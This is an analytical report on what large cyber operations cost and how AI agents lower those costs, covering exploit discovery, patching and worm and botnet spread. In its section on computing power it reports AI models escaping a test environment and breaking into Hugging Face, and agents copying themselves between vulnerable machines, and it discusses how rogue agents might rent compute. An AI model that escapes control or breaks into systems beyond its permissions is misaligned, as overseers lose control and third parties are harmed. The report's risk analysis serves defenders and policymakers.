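# Resource requirements for autonomous large-scale cyber operations by AI systems

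## What a large cyber operation consumes

A cyber operation is an organized effort to break into other people's computer systems in order to spy, steal, extort or disrupt. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of the skilled work, which limited how many systems one group could break into and how hard a target it could take on. AI agents, meaning AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by running commands and using software tools, can now do part of that work. How far they raise the limit depends on what operations consume: labor, software flaws, tools, servers, computing power, money and calendar time. Some people suspect that computing power would be the main constraint and that a large attack by AI would need vast amounts of it, but this view combines several claims that need different evidence.

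### The stages of an operation

An intrusion means entering one organization's network and moving through it to reach a goal. Security firms divide this process in slightly different ways. The best-known version is the "cyber kill chain" from the defense company Lockheed Martin, while IBM separates preparation (choosing an objective, studying the target from outside, and assembling tools and servers) from execution. Five stages are enough for counting the resources an intrusion uses: finding a flaw, gaining entry, moving through the network, keeping access, and producing the effect.

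Finding a flaw takes mostly expert labor. Attackers prize zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, but they can often do without one. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, as saying that for entering any large network, "persistence and focus will get you in". Older flaws also stay useful for a long time. Smeets reports that vendors take 150 days on average to fix flaws in the supervisory systems that run industrial equipment, and the owners then have to install the fix.

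To gain entry, attackers must also pay for domain names for fake websites, throwaway email addresses, and machines that relay commands. Smeets calls this control infrastructure, and attackers generally abandon it after a failed operation. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

Once inside, the attacker explores the network, collects passwords and wider permissions, and moves from machine to machine. Someone has to read what each machine holds and decide where to go next, so this stage also takes a lot of labor. Keeping access takes servers, because compromised machines usually have to report back to the attacker, and patience, because defenders can spot that traffic. After Russian hackers compromised Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds, identifying and redirecting the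 hackers' communications was central to revealing the breach, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025).

The last stage varies the most in the resources it requires. Copying files takes few, but sabotaging machinery can take more than all the earlier stages combined. Withers recounts that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged an Iranian nuclear facility, required years of intelligence collection on the specific equipment and a custom-built attack sequence.

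Much of the spending is not tied to a single stage of an operation. Smeets sorts what a state needs into people, exploits (working methods of using a flaw), toolset, infrastructure and organizational structure, and ranks people first. Many of these people are linguists, lawyers, analysts who know the target country, and staff who register accounts, rather than hackers. States also build what Smeets calls preparatory infrastructure, such as databases of possible targets and a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attackers or defenders. Unlike control infrastructure, it usually remains useful after an operation fails. Criminal groups can do without lawyers but still need paid staff, and Conti, which made its money from ransomware (extortion by locking or stealing an organization's data), kept employees on salary.

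A cyberattack runs at machine speed, but Withers estimates that preparing the most sophisticated operations takes months and thousands of hours of labor. An operation's workload is the number of skilled human hours it would take without AI, and a rough lower bound for a high-value target is 10,000 hours. An attacker has to prepare access long before knowing whether it will be useful, which Withers thinks partly explains why cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

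*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) treats these demands as barriers that have largely limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. It proposes tracking how far AI reduces the resources needed for each stage of an attack. Assessing each stage separately seems right, because an AI agent that makes it easy to break into a power station's network but lacks the expertise to tamper with its turbines would leave the resources needed for sabotage roughly unchanged.

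### Three meanings of "at scale"

An operation can be large because it takes over many weak devices. Such operations usually use worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, and botnets, sets of compromised machines under one controller. One famous botnet, Mirai, was made up of hijacked cameras and home routers. Since the same code runs everywhere, adding one more device takes almost no extra resources. But as *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out, the attempts against a given target typically all succeed or all fail, because a defense that stops one copy stops the others. The paper also considers what would change if the attackers were creative enough to make every attempt different, or could learn from their failures.

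"At scale" can also mean attacking many ordinary organizations, such as clinics, town governments and mid-sized companies. Their networks differ, so the attacker has to make decisions inside each one, and the labor grows with the number of victims. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will change this most for "trailing-edge" organizations, those with weaker defenses. It argues that more people will be able to launch more attacks for less money.

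Finally, people use the phrase for attacks on a few well-defended or physical targets, where the scale refers to the damage. Attacks on physical targets involve operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. Hijacking a hundred thousand cameras does not give an attacker access to a power station's control systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks per year, from "target uplift", the ability of a group that used to hit small victims to go after larger and possibly better-defended ones. In its models, AI raises the number of attacks. The paper has no simple equation for target uplift and offers only indirect indicators.

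### What it costs to run an AI model

The AI models are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and store what they have learned in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. According to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), a new training run takes tens of thousands of specialist chips and enormous energy, but the weights stay fixed afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The break-in did not change the models' weights.

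An attacker who uses an existing model therefore pays only for inference, which means running a trained model, while the developer bears the cost of training. Inference is priced by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. Withers reports that developers launch their most advanced models at tens of dollars per million output tokens, or about 750,000 words. Agents use tokens quickly because the model retains nothing between steps, so the software around it has to feed the goal back in each time, usually with a record of the work so far. However, Withers also reports that the price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020.

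Attackers can also run a model themselves, in which case the natural unit is the GPU-hour, meaning one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) working for one hour. For this they need an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. People often call such models open-source, though *Personhood credentials* (2024) notes that the developer may release only the weights and the code for running them, without the full training code. That distinction matters little to an attacker. The important difference is that a company can close the account of a customer who misuses its model, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

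### A cost model

Tests of AI hacking ability usually report a success rate, but a low rate is not necessarily reassuring. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that runs such tests, proposes instead measuring the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by that chance. At a 1% chance and $1 per attempt, a success costs $100 on average.

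In Irregular's own tests, one leading model solved a challenge involving a misused encryption scheme in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. On another challenge, which required moving between machines and exploiting a recently disclosed flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) also argues that evaluations should count cost, and criticizes the usual ones for measuring peak ability under generous inference budgets.

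Adding the spending that happens only once gives a model for a whole operation:

**total cost = fixed cost + number of successes × (cost per attempt ÷ chance of success)**

The fixed cost covers what an attacker buys or builds once, such as tools, testing and a database of targets. The rest is the marginal cost of each additional target, which consists of tokens, disposable servers and hours of human work.

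In a hypothetical example, a criminal group has spent $50,000 preparing to break into 100 companies. Its human hackers cost $1,000 per attempt and succeed one time in ten, so each entry costs $10,000 and the whole campaign, including preparation, costs $1.05 million. If the group instead uses AI agents that cost $10 per attempt and succeed one time in fifty, each entry costs $500 and the campaign costs $100,000, less than a tenth as much, even though the agents succeed only a fifth as often.

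The same arithmetic gives a different result for a single hard target. If preparation costs $2 million, each attempt costs $100,000 and one attempt in four works, the expected total is $2.4 million. Making the attempts free would save only a sixth of that. To lower the total much further, AI would have to shorten the months of preparation.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but fifty tries of one technique against one unchanged defense are closer to a single try. It also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences beyond the resources it uses. Irregular therefore excludes operations by skilled, often state-linked groups against a specific live system, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders or permanently close the path. The relevant measure in such cases is the chance of success within the few attempts available. Actual costs may also be higher than test results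 suggest because of live defenders, or lower if the attacker has better tools than the testers.

If a model never succeeds, the formula gives no result. Irregular suggests that testers then report how much they spent before stopping, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one they abandoned after $2. The company also observes in *Offense at Scale* that better models need fewer steps per attempt, succeed more often, or both, so progress in AI can change both parts of the fraction.

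### Three claims about computing power

According to Withers's history, most automated cyber tools have needed relatively little computation. A worm even runs on its victims' machines. This is evidence against **Claim A**, that the attack itself is computationally heavy, as weather forecasting is. Published defenses of this claim are hard to find.

**Claim B** is that running an AI model against many targets takes a lot of resources. Withers comes closest to holding this view. Running traditional software one more time costs almost nothing, but the best AI results increasingly depend on spending more on inference, so total spending could grow with the number of systems the AI has to cover. Withers worries mainly about defenders, though, because they have to protect everything while an attacker can pick a small portion to target.

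The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with Irregular, found that since November 2025 leading models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cyber tasks, where many earlier models had quickly plateaued. This does not settle claim B. Larger budgets raise the cost of each attempt, but if they raise the chance of success by a larger proportion, the cost per success falls. Claim B depends on the number of tokens per success, the price of a token and the number of targets.

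**Claim C** is that an AI with no willing provider, either because it has escaped its developer or because every company refuses to host it, would need its own data center. Its proponents make the point in different ways, none quite in those words. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, responds to an experiment in which AI agents copied themselves between deliberately vulnerable machines. He calls it "not currently feasible" for something as powerful as Anthropic's model Mythos to do the same, because of the resources involved. Mueller, a scholar of regulation whose views appear in Neuroscience News, argues more broadly that a runaway AI would need a power source and infrastructure to maintain itself, and that physics limits how much a machine can compute. An older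 essay in Discover expresses doubt that an escaped AI could infect every other system, because of the computing power it would need.

Others think AIs could overcome this obstacle. The research organization METR concluded in November 2024 that no decisive barrier would stop rogue AI agents from multiplying at scale, and described ways they could obtain computing power without legal standing, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* describes a scenario in which swarms of agents spread across dozens of cloud companies, using many small rentals instead of a single data center. The disagreement depends on how many chips one working copy of a capable model needs, how many copies an operation needs, and whether an AI could rent or steal the chips a few at a time without anyone shutting it down. Claim C does not apply to a human attacker who already has an account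 with an AI company, or who can rent chips and run an open-weight model on them.

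## Finding software flaws to exploit

In the cost model above, a working exploit is a fixed cost, since an attacker can use it against every target that runs the same software until the owners install a fix. The more targets the attacker reaches before then, the less the exploit adds to the cost of each intrusion. A $50,000 exploit adds $50 per intrusion if it is used in 1,000 intrusions, and $10,000 if it is used in only five.

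Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the cost of building exploits has long protected obscure software. An exploit takes much the same work to build whether a program has a hundred users or a hundred million, so attackers have concentrated on widely used programs. If each victim is worth $500 to a criminal, a $50,000 exploit has to work on 100 victims to break even, while a $2,000 exploit needs only four. At the lower price, niche web services and barely maintained devices become worth attacking.

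### Exploits built by people

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the policy research organization RAND, is the usual source for the human baseline. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to a collection of more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016, about 40% of which were still secret at the time. After a flaw was found, building a fully working exploit took a median of 22 days (Federal Times, *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers*, 2017). On average, 6.9 years passed before the public learned of a flaw.

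Individual lifetimes varied widely around that average. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, and no characteristic of a flaw indicated whether it would last. The collection held the kind of flaws that governments like to keep for spying, which may not be typical. Another RAND study, which used public records of flaws, found average lives of about three years for IT infrastructure and shorter ones for other categories of software. On either estimate, a few weeks of skilled work usually produced a tool that stayed usable for years.

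Ablon and Bogart found, however, that the buyer often sets an exploit's price, regardless of how long the flaw took to find. One research firm told them that its prices were three to five times those on the public list of Zerodium, a company that bought exploits, so published prices can be a poor guide to what buyers pay. An attacker who can build exploits with AI does not need to buy them, and may therefore save much more than the cost of 22 days' work.

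### What it costs AI to find a flaw

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, measured how well AI systems could find and fix software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone can read. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems found 54 of these flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. In the final they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA later offered bonus prizes for work on important software, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

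The seven teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, patching included. Language models accounted for $82,000 of this and other computing for the rest. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and contrasts this with bug bounties, the rewards that software makers pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. That comparison understates the cost of finding a flaw. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the $152 is the cost of any success that scored points, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, or an assessment of someone else's bug report. The teams were also working on the same flaws, so several successes could involve a single flaw.

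In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model initially offered only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to search open-source programs for flaws. They ran many copies at once and gave each a different file to focus on, so that they would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then checked each report. After the initial instruction, people rarely had to intervene. The staff also asked the model to build exploits for flaws that were already public.

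| Task | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash machines, and several dozen other findings |
| Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that processes video | About $10,000 | Several flaws, including a 16-year-old one that would be hard to exploit |
| An exploit for a known flaw in Linux | Under $1,000, half a day | Full control of a machine, for someone who already has an ordinary account on it |
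| An exploit combining two known flaws in Linux | Under $2,000, less than a day | Same as above |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker would have had to pay for all thousand runs. Even then, the flaw would not have let them break into a network, because it can be used to crash a machine but not to control it.

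The Linux exploits are closer to what an attacker needs, and they cover the same step as RAND's 22-day median, turning a flaw into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues picked these two exploits from a larger test, in which the model selected 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 and built working exploits for more than half of them. If each failed attempt cost no more than the more expensive of these two exploits, the average cost per working exploit, including failures, would be less than $4,000.

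The model could sometimes both find a flaw and write an exploit for it. After several hours of searching FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Users also seem to need less expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

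After several thousand scans of Linux, the model had found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but Linux's layered defenses kept it from exploiting any of them. When run once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, it took full control of the target in ten cases. Carlini and colleagues think that defenses which only make an exploit tedious to build will weaken, since a model can work through the tedious steps, but that those which create a hard barrier will remain useful.

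Progress has still been fast. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain the damage. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, AI models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

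The costs at this stage are evidence against claim B, that running AI against many targets takes a lot of resources. A thousand searches of an operating system cost less than many companies pay for a single security audit, and the attacker need not repeat them for each victim.

### The surge in patches

Anthropic also started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organizations used the model to check their own software. In the first month, they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

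Software makers began to release far more patches. In spring 2026, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual. In October 2026, the developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

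People still have to check and fix what the models find, and they have fallen far behind. In a running count for open-source software, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws on November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some without outside review, to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had patched 629. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

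Attackers can skip most of this work. They do not have to write reports or agree on a fix with anyone, and they can confirm that a flaw is real by getting an exploit to work on their own test machine.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced only 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, which sends findings without human review.

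VulnCheck has a point that the public evidence is still thin compared with the headline totals. But the low number of exploited flaws is weaker evidence of what AI could do for attackers, because Anthropic was looking for flaws to get them fixed and kept the details secret in the meantime. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier also criticizes that secrecy and denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If Schneier is right about the other models, restricting access to Mythos does less to stop attackers from finding flaws cheaply. Carlini and colleagues themselves report that Opus 4.6, which was already available to the public, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

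### Attacks that need no new flaw

Attackers with a stolen password can log in without exploiting a software flaw. Martin reports that, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a patch, because the owner has been slow to install it. Such an attack doesn't require finding a new flaw, and it may not require writing an exploit if someone has already published one.

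AI matters here mainly because it shortens the time between a patch and an exploit. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Carlini and colleagues, a skilled researcher has typically needed days to weeks to turn that information into a working exploit, whereas both of the Linux exploits took Mythos Preview less than a day.

Suppose an owner installs patches 30 days after their release. The system is exposed for 10 days if attackers need 20 days to build an exploit, and for 29 days if they need only one. An owner who installs patches after two weeks is safe from the slower attackers but exposed to the faster ones for 13 days.

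The surge in patches also creates a risk for defenders, because each patch helps attackers find a flaw they can exploit in systems that have not installed it. If software makers release five times as many patches and their customers install them no faster, attackers have more flaws to choose from at any given moment.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In principle, defenders have the advantage, because the maker of a program can fix a flaw once for everybody. The benefit depends on how quickly the fix reaches the machines that need it. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw reported by Mythos Preview, while Smeets gives a figure of 150 days for industrial supervisory systems. Installing the patch takes more time, and some equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues patches.

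Testing a patch and getting it installed probably take longer than writing it. The systems in DARPA's competition submitted patches in 45 minutes, but someone still has to make sure that a patch does not break anything, and then persuade or help the machines' owners to install it. Organizations that control both the code and the machines can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for its business customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

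Cheaper discovery therefore helps defenders most with cloud services and self-updating browsers, where one fix soon reaches nearly every user. It helps attackers most with hospital equipment, factory controllers and old routers, which owners must update by hand, if they can update them at all. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to turn to such neglected software.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because developers will be able to run the same models on new code before releasing it. They compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed random input into software to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but have since become a standard tool for defenders. Zhuo and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that attackers can profit even if they fail on most targets, and that defenders who look for flaws in advance still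 don't know how an attack will unfold.

These positions are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders later, and Carlini and colleagues warn of a "tumultuous" transition. In early November 2026, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws, according to Martin, but the NCSC warned that such a rise could come within months. The NCSC also believes defenders keep a structural advantage, because they own the systems under attack and can change them.

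AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret, because when one model can find it, another probably can too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a newly reported serious flaw before it publishes the details. In VulnCheck's figures, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November 2026, although some of these may reflect better record-keeping.

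Stockpiles of zero-days would be much less valuable if exploits stopped working sooner, and the states and brokers with large collections would lose the most. An exploit that costs $100,000 and lasts 6.9 years costs about $14,500 a year. If exploits lasted only six months, an attacker who always wanted one ready would have to spend $200,000 a year. Attackers who could make a new exploit for $5,000 whenever they needed one would spend only $60,000 a year, even if each lasted just a month.

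## How worms and botnets spread

A worm is the least resource-intensive way to use one exploit against many machines, because every machine it infects helps find the next. Worms and scanning botnets are also easier to measure than most cyber operations, because they send so much traffic to random addresses that researchers can estimate their size and speed by recording what arrives at blocks of unused addresses.

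### The growth equation

IPv4, the older and still common internet address system, has 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. The simplest worms find victims by random scanning. Each copy tries one random address after another, and when it reaches a vulnerable machine, it installs a new copy that does the same.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived an equation for this process. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Let K be the number of new machines that one copy infects per unit of time at the start, when nearly all of them are still free. As the worm spreads, more and more scans reach machines that already have it, and only the fraction 1 − a of the hits produces a new infection. The infected share therefore grows at this rate:

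**da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)**

At first the number of infections grows exponentially, doubling every 0.693 ÷ K (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Growth slows once the worm has infected about half the vulnerable machines, and stops when all of them are infected. Epidemics in a fixed population follow the same curve.

For a randomly scanning worm, K depends on how often a scan happens to reach a vulnerable machine:

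**K = scans per second × vulnerable machines ÷ 2^32**

A worm spreads faster if each copy scans faster or if more machines share the weakness. The attacker's own equipment affects only the number of copies at the start, not the rate of spread. Starting from 1,000 machines instead of one saves about ten doublings, which would have taken the fastest known worm a minute and a half.

### Code Red and Slammer

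That worm was Slammer, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software in January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that early on each copy made about 4,000 scans a second on average, and that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Multiplying these two numbers and dividing by 4.3 billion gives a K of 0.07 per second, or one new victim per copy every 14 seconds. The predicted doubling time is 9.9 seconds.

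The measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second. The small gap could come from an undercount of the victims, since 87,500 vulnerable machines would give 8.5 seconds. The same report's estimate that each copy infected seven machines a minute is probably too high, because at that rate the equation gives a doubling time of about six seconds.

At the measured rate, a single copy of Slammer would spread to half of 75,000 machines in a little over two minutes. The worm reached its full scanning rate after about three minutes and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten.

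Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, infected more machines than Slammer but spread far more slowly. It reached over 359,000 machines, with a doubling time of 37 minutes. With those numbers, the equation gives about four scans a second per copy, a thousandth of Slammer's rate.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, attribute the difference in speed between Code Red and Slammer to how they communicated. Code Red had to wait for each address to reply or for the attempt to time out. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, about as much text as three sentences, and fitted into a single packet that needed no reply. Its speed therefore depended on the victim's internet connection and hardly at all on the processor.

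### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two worms in 2017 spread partly by using EternalBlue, an expensive Windows exploit that their creators got for free. The US National Security Agency had developed it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April of that year. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

The WannaCry worm appeared in May 2017 and demanded a ransom from its victims. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that there were more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. The worm disrupted hospitals across England. It largely stopped spreading when a British security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

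NotPetya followed in June, and US prosecutors later charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over it. The attackers had hijacked the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used, so the first victims installed the worm as a routine update. Besides EternalBlue, the worm carried a tool that collected passwords from a machine's memory, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network.

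NotPetya forced the shipping company Maersk alone to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, though there is no reliable count of all the machines the worm reached. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The equation for random scanning does not describe NotPetya well because it spread mostly inside company networks, where machines have far more access to one another than unrelated machines on the internet do. The attackers also had to break into a software company before releasing the worm, a step Slammer did not require.

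### Botnets of cameras and TV boxes

Mirai appeared in August 2016. At first it spread by logging in to cameras, video recorders and home routers whose owners had never changed the factory-set passwords, so it didn't need a software flaw. It used a list of 62 username and password combinations.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* traces the botnet's start to a single address at a hosting company. That address scanned the internet for about two hours, and the botnet emerged about 40 minutes after the scan ended. Within a minute, 834 devices were scanning. The botnet had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The speed of the first few minutes suggests that the first scan had produced a list of devices to infect.

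Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that Mirai initially doubled in size every 75 minutes, taking twice as long as Code Red. They suggest that it spread more slowly because the devices were too weak to scan quickly, password guesses often failed, or the servers installing the program could not keep up. The botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

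Three American men aged 20 and 21 pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating and running Mirai. Their system needed only a few kinds of server: one to collect reports of vulnerable devices, one to install the program on them, and one to send out commands. They could use it to launch distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working. One attack on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs exceeded 600 gigabits per second.

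Someone posted Mirai's source code on a hackers' forum in September 2016, which removed most of the initial development work for anyone who wanted a botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues soon found 33 separate groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure. People still build on the code ten years later. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such botnet.

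The record-breaking DDoS botnets of 2025 and 2026 were several times larger. Aisuru began in 2024 by infecting the same kinds of device that Mirai had. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Aisuru's operators moved on to Android TV boxes in about August 2025, using a second program called Kimwolf.

Random scanning cannot reach most TV boxes, because home routers block incoming connections. The Kimwolf botnet got past the routers through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. A flaw in these services let Kimwolf reach other devices in the same homes. It infected millions of TV boxes almost overnight, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

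In March 2026, authorities in the US, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. By then the four had together infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, 50 times the size of the Mirai attack on Krebs. If all three million devices had taken part, each would have needed to send only 10 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage.

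Kimwolf has since split into much smaller pieces, after dozens of proxy services fixed the flaw it depended on. Attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third (The Hacker News, *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%*, 2026). But the botnet did not disappear. A new version had been running since February, before the police seized its servers (Bada, *Boîtiers Android TV*, 2026).

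Some of the largest botnets did not have to spread, because the malware was already on the devices when people bought them. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts BadBox 2.0, a botnet of such pre-infected Android products, at more than 10 million devices. In late October 2026, Google and its partners cut off the control servers of another botnet, XCPE, with more than 1.3 million devices. According to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026), Google is highly confident that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, deliberately built in the hidden access and sold it to criminals. Building a botnet this way required no scanning or exploits, and customers paid for the hardware.

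### Who supplied the computing power

| Worm or botnet | Machines reached | Who was behind it | Program size | Computing power the attacker supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | Over 359,000 | Unknown | 4 KB | One machine would have been enough |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | Unknown | 0.4 KB | One machine would have been enough |
| Mirai (2016) | 600,000 at its peak, including variants | Three men aged 20 and 21, then many imitators | Roughly 100 KB | One hosted address for the first scan, then a few kinds of server |
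| WannaCry (2017) | Over 200,000 | North Korea, according to the US and UK | Under 4,000 KB | One machine would have been enough to start it |
| NotPetya (2017) | At least 49,000, at Maersk alone | Russian military intelligence, according to the US | Under 400 KB | A software company's hijacked update servers |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad (2024–2026) | Over 3 million combined | Criminals who sold access to others | Varies by version | Rented servers and domain names |
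| XCPE (until 2026) | Over 1.3 million | Videostrong, according to Google | Part of the built-in software | Control servers |

The attackers used their victims' machines for nearly all of the computing power, and those machines did not have to be powerful. Most Mirai devices scanned at an estimated rate of under 250 bytes per second, though Antonakakis and colleagues call that estimate too low. Each copy of Slammer sent about 6,000 times as much.

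Searching the internet for victims is a small job, even without help from infected machines. One machine scanning at Slammer's average rate could make 4.3 billion scans, as many as there are IPv4 addresses, in about 12 days. The fastest copy that Moore and colleagues observed made 26,000 scans a second and could have made that many in about two days.

Claim A, that the attack itself requires a lot of computation, is therefore wrong for worms and botnets. It is also implausible for most intrusions into a single organization, where the attacker mainly sends commands and reads the replies. A few tasks do benefit from powerful chips, such as guessing passwords stored in scrambled form in stolen files. But attackers can often avoid that work, for example by using a device's default password.

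### What limits a worm

A worm that relies on a single weakness can infect only the machines that have it. Slammer could search the whole internet in minutes, but it found fewer than two vulnerable machines per 100,000 addresses. Patching reduces both the number of machines such a worm can infect and the speed at which it finds the remaining ones.

Code Red's two outbreaks show the size of this effect. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each copy infected 1.8 machines an hour during the first outbreak, but only 0.7 when the worm became active again 11 days later. Since the program had not changed, the number of vulnerable machines must have fallen by about 60%. Their first estimate implies that infections doubled every 23 minutes, while Moore and colleagues report a doubling time of 37 minutes, but the ratio between the two outbreaks matters more here than the exact speed.

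Patches have to be installed before a fast worm starts spreading. Slammer's victims had six months to install one. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against such worms have to be automatic.

Slammer's copies also slowed each other down by competing for the same overloaded connections. At 4,000 scans a second each, all 75,000 copies would have made 300 million scans a second, but the actual peak was about 55 million. Although the worm contained no destructive code, the congestion led to canceled flights and cash machine failures. Such side effects are a serious drawback for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

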